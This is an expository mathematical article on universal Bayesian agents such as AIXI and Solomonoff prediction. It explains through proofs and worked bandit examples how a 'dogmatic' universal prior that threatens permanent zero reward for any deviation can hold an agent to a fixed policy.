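# Bad universal priors: how the threat of punishment can hold a universal Bayesian agent to a fixed policy

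## Universal Bayesian agents and their priors

A universal Bayesian agent is an idealised decision maker that starts by giving every computable world a nonzero probability. These starting probabilities are its prior. The agent revises them as it sees more, and takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward on average. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical model of general intelligence. Since the prior rules out no computable world, one might expect experience to correct any errors in it.

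That expectation can fail. Suppose an agent faces a row of levers and the first gives a small reward. If the agent believes that pulling any other lever would end all reward for good, it will pull the first one forever and never test that belief. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a universal prior can trap AIXI in this way, and can similarly hold it to almost any computable policy.

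### Actions, percepts and value

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions drive its motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

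A policy π is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories the policy would never bring about. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability ν(e | h a) of the next percept e, given the history h and the latest action a. Much of reinforcement learning assumes more, for instance that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, or that the agent can always get back to where it was. The theory of universal agents drops both assumptions, so a percept may depend on an action taken a million steps earlier, and some actions may be impossible to undo.

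Over an endless life, good and mediocre policies can both earn infinite total reward, so the theory multiplies the reward at step t by a discount γₜ and requires the discounts to have a finite sum. Γₜ is the sum of the discounts from step t onward, and the effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a small share of Γₜ remains. If that share is 1 per cent, geometric discounting with γₜ = 0.99^t gives a horizon of 459 steps, however old the agent is. With γₜ = 1/t², the horizon at step t is roughly 99t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. An agent may also have a finite lifetime m, in which case the discount is 0 after step m and later rewards don't matter to it.

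The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by Γₜ so that it lies between 0 and 1:

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … ]

The same quantity has a recursive form. If a is the action that π takes after h, and r is the reward contained in percept e, then

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ ν(e | h a) · [ γₜr + Γₜ₊₁ · V(π, ν, h a e) ],

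where the sum runs over all percepts e. The value now is the average, over what might happen next, of the immediate reward plus the value of the situation to which it leads. An optimal policy for ν is one that reaches the highest possible value after every history. Such a policy always exists here, because rewards are bounded, the discounts have a finite sum, and the agent has only finitely many actions and percepts to consider at each step.

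### Every computable environment

If the agent knew the true environment, it could find a good policy by planning. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out the main idea behind AIXI, which is to replace the unknown environment in the recursion with a weighted mixture of all the candidate environments.

The weights come from the lengths of programs. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine, much as a laptop can emulate an old games console. We choose one such machine, U, as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very small K, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the record. Changing the reference machine changes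 K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the two machines and not on x.

No algorithm can determine which programs compute a genuine environment, with probabilities that sum to 1, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A program may run forever without producing its next percept, and no general test can detect this in advance. We therefore can't list only the programs that compute genuine environments and assign weights to them.

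The theory therefore also allows defective environments, which it describes with semimeasures, where the probabilities of the next percept may sum to less than 1. These semimeasures need only be lower semicomputable, meaning that some program produces a rising sequence of lower bounds that converges to the true probability, although nobody can tell at any given point how far the current bound is from it. For example, suppose a machine runs on random bits. The longer it runs, the more inputs are found to produce a given percept, and the total probability of those inputs is a lower bound that never decreases.

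If ν gives probability 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other one, the remaining 0.1 belongs to no percept. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets this gap as the agent's chance of dying, and proves that for an agent that maximises value it is equivalent to a chance of entering a state with reward 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter give an example, which allows rewards above 1 for convenience. One action always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 2 but half the time ends the interaction before giving it. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the safe action has value 1, and always taking the risky one has value 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to interpret the gap as ignorance about what comes next. The interpretation doesn't affect the results on bad priors, and Leike and Hutter treat semimeasures mainly as a technical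 trick.

The agent appears to assume very little about the world, only that the true environment is in the class. Leike argues that this is a weak assumption because current physical theories are computable and no evidence suggests that the universe is not.

### The universal mixture and AIXI

A program can enumerate all lower semicomputable environments as ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Let K(ν) be the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment's number in this enumeration. The standard universal prior then gives ν the weight

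w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 30-bit description about one billionth. Every weight is positive, and together they sum to at most 1. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted average of all the environments:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions).

A second way to define an equivalent mixture is to run U on the agent's actions and a stream of coin flips in place of a program. The mixture assigns percepts the probability that U prints them. Coin flips are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so this mixture also favors simplicity.

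Other weights also work, such as 1/(i(i+1)) for the i-th environment in the list, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025) mention in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A prior is universal if it gives every environment in the class positive weight, so the weights can be almost arbitrarily uneven.

As the agent acts, it revises the weights by Bayes' rule. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the update as a single step: after action a and percept e, multiply each w(ν) by ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a). An environment that gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did gains weight, and one that had excluded the percept falls to zero. Two environments that assign equal probabilities to everything the agent actually sees keep the same ratio of weights forever. The value of a policy under the mixture is then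 the average of its values in the separate environments, with the current weights:

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h).

AIXI is the optimal policy for ξ. When two actions tie for the highest value, it may take either, so the name strictly covers several policies. AIXI has no separate incentive to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that it tries something new only if its current beliefs imply that the knowledge will bring more reward later.

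AIXI is also incomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even approach its choices through a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right one. Ties are part of the difficulty, because no finite calculation can in general confirm that two actions have exactly the same value. Such a series of guesses is possible for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

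### Two levers and three environments

A mixture of three environments is enough to show how the calculation works. The agent pulls either a left or a right lever, receives a reward of 0 or 1, and observes nothing else. The discount is γₜ = 0.9^t.

- **Generous**: left pays 1 half the time, and right pays 1 every time.
- **Stingy**: left pays 1 a quarter of the time, and right never pays but does no harm.
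- **Punishing**: left pays 1 half the time, as in Generous, but the first pull of right sends the agent to hell, a state in which every reward from then on is 0 whatever the agent does.

Suppose Punishing has a one-bit description on the reference machine, and Generous and Stingy have two-bit descriptions. The weights are then 1/2 for Punishing and 1/4 for each of the other two. Pulling left forever has the value 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4375.

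If the agent starts with right and gets a reward of 1, it learns that it is in Generous and can collect 1 at every step. If it gets 0, it goes back to the left lever. That helps only in Stingy, where the value is then 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The expected value of starting with right is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.225 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.306. This is less than the value of starting with left, so the agent pulls left.

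Suppose this first pull gives a reward of 1. The mixture assigned this outcome probability 0.4375. Generous and Punishing each assigned it 0.5, so the agent multiplies their weights by 0.5/0.4375, or about 1.14. Stingy assigned it 0.25, so the agent multiplies its weight by about 0.57. The table shows the weights a little further on, and its last row shows where they end up if the true environment is Generous.

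| History | Generous | Stingy | Punishing | Value of staying left | Best value starting with right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulls yet | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.306 |
| Left paid 1 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.464 | 0.318 |
| Left paid 1, then 0 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.533 | 0.450 | 0.312 |
| Left, very many times | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The agent learns to discard Stingy and correctly estimates that the left lever earns 0.5 per pull. But Generous and Punishing make the same predictions for every pull of the left lever, so their weights stay at one to two. With that ratio, the agent expects more reward from the left lever after any sequence of rewards, so it keeps pulling left, although the right lever would have earned twice as much.

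If Generous instead takes one bit to describe and Punishing takes two, starting with right is worth about 0.556, and no plan that starts with left can be worth more than 0.55. So the agent pulls right on the first step and collects 1 at every step.

### The choice of reference machine

The number of bits needed to describe an environment depends on the reference machine U, so U is a parameter of AIXI. Hutter nevertheless presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, and Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on value under ignorance, still call it "nearly parameter-free".

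Researchers who work on prediction often treat the choice of universal machine as harmless. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), the choice matters little once everyone has agreed on a suitable machine. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, but allow that it may matter in practice.

The choice of machine matters more for an agent that acts. Shifting K by a constant multiplies the weights by a constant factor, and in the lever example, changing each of two weights by a factor of two made the difference between an agent that earns 0.5 per step forever and one that earns 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no equivalent of the theorem that makes Kolmogorov complexity nearly independent of the machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also warns that AIXI will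 not converge to optimal behaviour under a badly chosen universal prior. Yet the definition of AIXI requires only a universal Turing machine and does not specify which one.

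## What a bad universal prior costs a pure predictor

The theory of prediction also leaves the choice of reference machine open, but a bad choice does much less harm there. A pure predictor receives symbols one at a time and gives probabilities for the next one. It takes no actions and its forecasts don't affect the data, so an environment is just a rule that gives the probability of each symbol based on the symbols before it.

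Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal predictor of this kind in 1964. It uses the coin-flip mixture described earlier, but without actions. M(x) is the probability that the output of U starts with the string x. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

### The invariance theorem

A Python program won't run on a computer that understands only C, but it will run once someone supplies a Python interpreter written in C. The same trick works between any two universal machines U and V. Some fixed program, the compiler, makes U behave exactly like V. Put it in front of any program for V, and the result is a program for U with the same output. If the compiler is c bits long, then

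K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

A compiler in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, perhaps with a different constant. If c is the length of the longer compiler, the two complexities never differ by more than c. This is the invariance theorem. The constant doesn't depend on x because the same compiler works for every string.

The argument also applies to probabilities. Coin flips produce the compiler with probability 2^(−c), and after that U processes the remaining flips just as V would. So M_U(x) is at least 2^(−c) · M_V(x) for every x.

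Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, use a similar decomposition to compare three published definitions. A program for a universal machine consists of a code that names some machine Tᵢ, followed by a program for Tᵢ. Random flips produce a code of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M is a weighted average of the outputs of all machines, which makes it a universal mixture. Conversely, for any universal mixture whose weights some program can approximate from below, Wood and colleagues construct a machine whose codes have exactly those weights as their probabilities. The two definitions therefore produce the same class of distributions (apart from a technicality about the empty string), and choosing the weights amounts to choosing the machine. For a given machine, however, the coin-flip mixture and the mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)) may differ by a constant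 factor.

The third definition requires only dominance, which means that the distribution must be lower semicomputable and, for each environment in the class, must give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the environment gives it. Every universal mixture meets this definition, but so do some distributions that aren't universal mixtures. A universal mixture always gives a little probability to the output stopping after any string x, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Wood and colleagues alter a dominant distribution so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. The result is still dominant, but it gives no probability to the output stopping before the first bit, so it isn't a universal mixture. This difference doesn't affect convergence, which requires only dominance.

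### How many errors the predictor can make

Suppose the data are a computable sequence α, such as the binary digits of π, and the environment that always outputs α has weight 2^(−K(α)). For every n, the mixture assigns the first n symbols of α a probability of at least 2^(−K(α)), because that environment alone contributes this much.

Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol to which it assigns the higher probability. Each time it is wrong, it had given the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the sequence so far at least halves. That can happen at most K(α) times. On a sequence with a 100-bit description, the predictor therefore makes at most 100 errors, however long the sequence continues. Switching to a machine with a 50-bit compiler raises the limit to 150.

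Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also bounds the predictor's confidence. The differences between 1 and the probability it assigns to the true symbol at each step add up to at most K(α) · ln 2 over the whole sequence, or about 69 for a 100-bit description.

When the data are random, even someone who knows the source μ will keep making errors, so we compare the predictor's probabilities with the true ones. The expected sum over all time of a squared distance between them is at most K(μ) · ln 2. Hutter also argues that no other reasonable prior can improve on this by more than a constant, and that for most sources on the order of K(μ) errors are unavoidable.

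These bounds limit the total error but set no time by which the errors must stop. After n ones in a row, the mixture gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)). This probability is higher when n has a short description, as 2^20 does, because "print 2^20 ones and then a zero" is a short program. The predictor is therefore less sure of another one after 2^20 ones than after a typical number of ones of similar size. The bound on the total error limits how often this can happen.

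### How large the constant can be

Given an ordinary machine U, one can build a machine V that does nothing unless its program starts with m zeros, in which case V runs the rest as U would. V is universal, but it has no useful program of m bits or fewer. The shortest program for any sequence therefore has more than m bits, which raises the error limit above m and allows all of the first m forecasts to be wrong. Leike and Hutter note that nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in this case.

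V's forecasts are no worse than U's, although the guarantee has become useless. The padding multiplies the weight of every environment by 2^(−m), and this factor cancels when the predictor compares the possible next symbols.

A reference machine causes real errors only if it gives wrong hypotheses more weight than right ones. Suppose the data are all zeros, and the prior gives weight 1/2 to the sequence 1111…, 1/4 to 0111…, 1/8 to 00111…, and the remaining 1/8 to an ordinary universal mixture. This prior is still a universal mixture, so some reference machine produces it.

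The predictor first forecasts a 1, since more than half the probability is on that symbol. The first symbol is actually a 0, which rules out 1111…, but at least half of the remaining weight is on 0111…, so the predictor forecasts a 1 again. The same thing happens a third time. After three wrong forecasts, only the ordinary mixture is left, and the predictor continues as that mixture would after three 0s. With a thousand such sequences instead of three, the first thousand forecasts would all be wrong, even though a string of 0s is about the simplest data possible.

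In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls such machines "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to cover things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, and whether "all emeralds are green" or "all emeralds are grue" is the simpler hypothesis depends on which words the language starts with. Similarly, "ten zeros and then ones" has a shorter program on a gruesome machine than "zeros forever".

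Hutter accepts that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler "can be arbitrary", and proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge before the new data. The predictor then makes most of its errors before it reaches the new data. A bound on future errors supports this. Suppose the data repeat one image that takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors is about a million, but once the predictor has seen the image, the bound on future errors is a small constant.

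This helps with machines that nobody designed to mislead. However, someone who knew the background material could design a machine that gives short programs to hypotheses that reproduce all of it and predict wrongly only afterwards. Hutter claims only that the predictions become less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines. He suggests that a reasonable constant might be 100, or "maybe even" 2^30 (about a billion).

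### Why the data correct the bias

In the lever example, the agent never learned that the right lever was safe because it never pulled it. A predictor can't avoid testing its hypotheses like this, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted and then uses Bayes' rule to adjust the weight of every hypothesis.

Some false hypotheses survive for a long time. "A million zeros, then ones" makes the same predictions as "zeros forever" for a million steps, but the next symbol rules out one of them. A false hypothesis that always agrees with the truth about the actual data keeps its weight but causes no errors, because the predictor only has to forecast those data. An agent also has to judge actions it hasn't taken, and Leike and Hutter find that invariance fails for these judgments.

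In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that shows precisely how data correct a predictor's prior. It applies when the data come from a distribution P and the predictor uses a distribution Q that gives positive probability to every event to which P does (P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q). With probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event, conditional on the data so far, then shrinks to zero. Every universal mixture dominates every computable source, so it meets this condition whenever the true source is computable. The predictions of any two universal mixtures therefore converge to those of the true source, and so to each other.

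Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, which have a combined probability of zero. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) investigated whether the predictor converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning every sequence that passes all effective tests of randomness for its source. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) describes their counterexample for fair coin flips and extends it to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition. If the source is a single computable sequence, there are no exceptions, because that sequence has probability 1.

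### A dilemma over computable approximations

No program can compute a universal mixture exactly, but defenders usually reply that programs can approximate it, for instance by limiting how long they search for short descriptions. Defenders usually answer the objection that the reference machine is arbitrary by saying that different universal mixtures converge. Neth argues that these two defences conflict, because the approximations need not converge.

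The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor p, it builds a binary sequence that starts with 0 and continues at each step with the symbol to which p assigns the lower probability, or 0 if they tie. The sequence is computable because p is. Each symbol after the first has probability at most 1/2 under p, so the whole sequence has probability zero. Every computable predictor therefore excludes some computable sequence, which a universal mixture never does.

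Two approximations may exclude different sequences, in which case the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins doesn't apply. Neth illustrates this with a predictor that is certain of endless zeros and another that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip. If only zeros arrive, the first continues to give endless zeros probability 1 and the second probability 0. Neither is a serious approximation to a universal mixture, so the example shows only that computability doesn't ensure agreement. Neth likewise claims only that convergence is not guaranteed.

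Weakening the condition helps little. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for agreement about the whole future. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) studies only agreement about the near future and shows that computable predictors reach it on suitably random data if they start out sufficiently close. But its definitions of "sufficiently close" all imply absolute continuity, so its result doesn't cover the predictors in Neth's argument.

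The best reply Neth considers is that an approximation is only a tool for calculation. Someone's actual beliefs may be the exact universal mixture, which they estimate with a program, just as people use decimals to estimate π. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that any physical agent could hold beliefs it can't compute. If everything the agent does follows from a computable prior, it is unclear what would make it true that the agent had one incomputable prior and not another.

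A more modest defence seems better, using approximations that give positive weight to every sequence some program produces within a set time per symbol. The predictions of any two such approximations will agree in the long run on those sequences, whichever reference machines they started from. Neth would object, correctly, that this assumes more about the world than computability. The reference machine stops mattering in the long run only if the data come from a source within the time limit.

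### Approximate predictors and the cost of changing machines

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much an approximation can lose. They have in mind neural networks trained to predict the next symbol on data from a mixture ξ. The gap η between the trained predictor and ξ is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode data from ξ using the trained predictor's probabilities instead of ξ's own.

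Averaged over environments with the prior's weights, the approximation adds at most about 0.7η to the total squared error, but in a single environment μ it can add on the order of η · 2^K(μ). To show that such losses occur, Li and Teng choose an opening string that is very unlikely under the mixture and replace the forecasts after it with coin flips. If the opening has a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, a gap of 0.01 bits allows more than 10,000 forecasts to be replaced. In an environment that always begins with that string, the predictor uses coin flips for all of them.

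If the predictor is computable, Putnam's construction limits these results to sequences of limited length. A finite gap over an infinite sequence would imply a finite total error in every computable environment. But the predictor never assigns the true next symbol of Putnam's sequence a probability above 1/2, so its total error grows without limit. The gap can be finite over any fixed length, and the bounds then apply.

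Li and Teng also consider a predictor trained with one reference machine and tested with the weights of another. If the complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the predictor's average error exceeds that of the exact mixture for the new machine by an amount of the order of at most

c + 4^c · η.

The factor 4^c arises because changing the machine can multiply an environment's weight by 2^c, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 can contribute another factor of 2^c. The guarantee keeps its form and doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. For an exact mixture, η is zero, which leaves only the additive constant c. For an approximation, a 10-bit difference multiplies the gap by about a million, and a 100-bit difference by about 10^60. These figures are upper limits, so the actual loss may be far smaller, but with compilers of realistic length the bound is too loose to be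 useful.

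## A prior that threatens punishment for leaving one policy

Unlike a predictor, the agent in the lever example could avoid the test that would have corrected it. That example had only three environments and a threat designed for them. Leike and Hutter obtain the same result from a mixture of every computable environment, and their threat can keep the agent following almost any policy, even one that makes a robot drive in circles forever. They call such a prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology".

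The theorem starts from a computable deterministic policy π, a universal mixture ξ whose weights some program can approximate from below, and a number ε greater than 0. A history is consistent with π if every action in it is the one π would have taken at that point. The theorem states that there is another universal mixture, ξ′, with this property:

After every history h that is consistent with π and has V(π, ξ, h) > ε, the action π(h) is the only optimal action under ξ′.

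An AIXI agent that uses ξ′ therefore follows π from the first step, for as long as ξ expects π to earn more than ε. No other action ties with π's choice then, so the agent's tie-breaking rule doesn't matter.

### The punishing environment

The proof begins by defining an environment ν with two modes. As long as every action so far is the one π prescribes, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. At the first different action, ν switches permanently to a single percept, an empty observation with reward 0. In symbols, ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) equals

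- ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), if all actions up to step t agree with π;
- ξ(e₁…eₖ₋₁ | a₁…aₖ₋₁), if the first deviation came at step k and every percept from step k onward is the zero percept;
- 0 in every other case.

The second line is the probability of what happened before the deviation, since each zero percept after the deviation has probability 1. The punishment starts with the percept that follows the deviating action and continues even if the agent goes back to π.

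The threat lasts because ν makes the same predictions as ξ while the agent follows π, and these predictions improve with experience just as ξ's do. A cruder environment might give a reward of exactly 0.5 at every step while the agent follows π and 0 forever once it deviates. If the agent followed π and received any other reward, it would rule out this environment, and the threat would no longer hold it to π.

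To be a candidate, ν must belong to the class of lower semicomputable environments. Its percepts don't depend on future actions, and the probabilities of the next percept never sum to more than 1, because they come either from ξ or from a single certain percept. There must also be a program that produces rising lower bounds on ν's probabilities. Given a history, this program runs π on each part of it and compares the results with the actions the agent took. The comparison takes finite time and determines which of the three cases applies. The program then outputs either 0 or the lower bounds for ξ, which exist because ξ is lower semicomputable.

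The proof needs π to be computable at this step. Without a way to calculate π's actions, the program might treat an action as conforming and raise its lower bound on the probability of a percept with reward 1. If the action later turned out to be a deviation, the correct probability would be 0, but the program can't reduce a lower bound it has already raised. The theorem therefore doesn't cover policies that no program can compute, such as AIXI's own.

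If the agent has a finite lifetime m, π need not be computable. Only finitely many histories can occur in m steps, so a program can store π's action for each of them in a table. Leike and Hutter conclude that for every policy there is some universal mixture under which only that policy's actions are optimal for such an agent.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" considers only deterministic policies. Leike's thesis also allows policies that choose at random, but its version of the theorem explicitly requires a deterministic policy. If π tossed a coin between two actions, neither would count as a deviation. The environment could punish every other action, but the agent would then choose between these two by their expected value. Tossing a coin is never worth more than taking the better of the two actions, so no prior can make it the only optimal choice.

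### Mixing the threat into a universal prior

Since ν is in the class, ξ already gives it some weight, though usually a tiny one. The dogmatic prior increases this weight to more than a half:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, by the following lemma. Let ξ be a universal mixture with weights w, let ρ be any environment in the class, and let q and q′ be rational numbers with q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. Then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture. Its weights are those of ξ multiplied by q, with q′ added to the weight of ρ. Every environment still has a positive weight, and the weights sum to at most q + q′. Because q and q′ are rational, a program can still approximate the new weights from below.

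Here ρ is ν, q is ε/2 and q′ is 1/2. The weights q and q′ sum to (1 + ε)/2, which is at most 1 unless ε exceeds 1, and then the theorem is vacuous because no value is above 1. If ε is irrational, we can use a slightly smaller rational number, and the theorem then covers at least as many histories. The remaining weight, (1 − ε)/2, is not assigned to any environment. The definition of a universal prior allows this, and the missing weight cancels when the agent compares actions.

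With ε = 0.1, every environment keeps at least a twentieth of its original weight. This would hardly matter to a pure predictor, because dividing the weight of the true sequence by 20 raises the limit on the predictor's total future errors by about four. An agent is harmed by how it acts on the other half of the weight.

### Why experience leaves the threat intact

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and the history is h. Bayes' rule gives ν a share of the agent's belief equal to

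½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)).

Because ν copies ξ on such histories, ν(h) and ξ(h) are equal and cancel. The share of ν is therefore 1/(1+ε), and the share of ξ is ε/(1+ε). Neither share depends on h, so both stay the same however long the history is and whatever the agent has seen.

The agent can stay with its policy even when the evidence favours leaving. Suppose the robot's camera shows a second robot that abandoned the circle and now receives far more reward. ν and ξ assign this observation the same probability, so it doesn't change the odds between them. ξ may now predict a high reward for leaving, but the agent assigns ξ only a small probability.

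The agent otherwise learns normally. Within ξ's share of the prior, environments that predict badly lose weight to those that predict well, and the same happens in the copy of ξ inside ν. Leike and Hutter cite an earlier theorem of Hutter's that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. An agent with a dogmatic prior can therefore learn to estimate the value of following π very accurately while remaining wrong about every alternative.

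*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* traces beliefs like this to a 1995 game theory paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on Bayesian players who observe only part of what happens. If each player's prior gives some weight to the truth, the players approach a subjective equilibrium, in which each acts optimally given its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them.

In a repeated game where players see every move and know their own payoffs, their play then also comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the others' actual strategies. This guarantee fails when players must learn their rewards from experience, because they can be wrong about the rewards for actions they never take. A dogmatic agent ends up in an equilibrium that rests on such mistaken beliefs, so its lock-in is a stable outcome of correct Bayesian updating, and more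 data from the same policy won't end it.

### Comparing staying with leaving

The last step compares values, using the fact that a plan's value under ξ′ is the average of its values under ν and ξ, weighted by their shares. For a single step, this is the usual rule for expected values. To extend it to an endless future, Leike and Hutter work backwards and show that if the rule holds from step t + 1 onward, it also holds from step t. The two sides match because Bayes' rule changes the shares after each percept by exactly the factors needed. The backward argument can start at a distant enough step because rewards beyond it contribute almost nothing.

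In the first case, the agent takes π's action and continues with π. Then ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to everything that follows, so the value is V(π, ξ, h) under both, which is above ε by assumption. The best plan that starts with π's action is worth at least as much.

Now consider any other action. In ν it leads to hell, so its value there is 0 whatever the agent does next. Its value in ξ can't exceed 1. The weighted average is therefore at most

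(1/(1+ε)) · 0 + (ε/(1+ε)) · 1 = ε/(1+ε),

which is less than ε. Staying is worth more than ε and leaving is worth less, so π's action is the only optimal one, and the proof is complete.

The proof shows that the agent would stay with π even if, under ξ, another action were certain to bring the maximum reward forever. The number ε sets both how little π may earn before the guarantee lapses and how strong the threat is, since the odds of ν against ξ are 1 to ε. A smaller ε strengthens the threat and lowers the reward π must earn, so the designer of a dogmatic prior has every reason to choose a very small one.

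### A bandit with two arms

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different rates. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. Neither arm does any harm. The policy π always pulls A, and ε is 0.1, so the agent's mixture is ξ′ = 0.5ν + 0.05ξ. The table shows the calculation once the agent has pulled A often enough for ξ to estimate A's payout rate accurately.

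| | Weight in ξ′ | Share of belief | Value of pulling A forever | Value of pulling B now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment ν | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture ξ | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
| The agent's mixture ξ′ | 0.55 | 1 | 0.3 | at most 0.091 |

If ξ correctly expected 0.9 from arm B, the agent would value pulling it at about 0.082. To match the 0.3 from arm A, arm B would need a value of 3.3 under ξ, but the maximum is 1. So the agent pulls A forever and gets a third of the reward it could. A single pull of B would give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and that reward would refute ν, since ν allows only zeros after a deviation. Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a nonzero expected reward in this way.

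The theorem's assumption is about π's expected value under ξ, which may differ from arm A's true average reward of 0.3. With bad luck, this expected value can fall to 0.1 or below. Suppose ξ estimated A's average reward by Laplace's rule, (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2). Eight zeros in a row at the start, which have a probability of about 6 per cent, would lower the estimate to 1/10, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent stays. With ε = 0.01, the same failure would take 98 zeros in a row, which have a probability of less than one in a trillion.

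The theorem also wouldn't apply, even to the first pull, if the expected reward from arm A under ξ started below ε. For any finite number of steps, a small enough ε avoids this. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and the expected reward from π under ξ is above 0 after each of them, because ξ always assigns some weight to environments that give high rewards.

### A punishing twin for every environment

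The first proof relies on ξ belonging to the class of environments that it averages, so ν can copy ξ and still be in the class. Many other classes don't contain their own mixtures. One example is the class of environments that always produce a next percept and whose probabilities a program can compute exactly. Putnam's construction shows that a mixture covering this whole class can't be a member of it.

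Leike's thesis also proves the result without relying on semimeasures. This second proof gives each environment σ a punishing twin τ(σ), which behaves like σ as long as the agent follows π and sends the agent to hell at the first deviation. If σ and π are both computable, so is τ(σ).

The new prior moves a fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin, so an environment σ with weight w(σ) keeps εw(σ). Two environments that differ only in what happens off the policy have the same twin, which receives weight from both. Some environments already punish every deviation, so they are their own twins and lose no weight. The total weight doesn't change, and no environment's weight drops to zero.

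Let ρ be the average of all the twins, with the original weights of the environments they came from. The agent's mixture is then

ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ.

On every history consistent with π, each environment agrees with its twin, so ξ agrees with ρ and their weights in ξ′ stay at ε and 1 − ε respectively. Following π has value V(π, ξ, h), which again exceeds ε by assumption. Any other action has value 0 under ρ and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε.

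The lever example contained one such pair. The policy there was to pull the left lever forever. Punishing was the twin of Generous under that policy, and Stingy had none. Suppose the original prior gives Generous and Stingy a weight of 1/2 each, and ε is 0.1. The table tracks the agent as before, and its last row again applies to the case where Generous is the true environment.

| History | Generous | Its twin | Stingy | Its twin | Value of staying left | Best value starting with right |
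|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulls yet | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.061 |
| Left paid 1 | 0.067 | 0.600 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.417 | 0.074 |
| Left, very many times | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

The agent learns which pair it is in and rules out both Stingy and its twin, but the odds within each pair remain one to nine. As the agent becomes surer that it is in Generous or its twin, the right lever looks slightly better, but its value never rises above ε.

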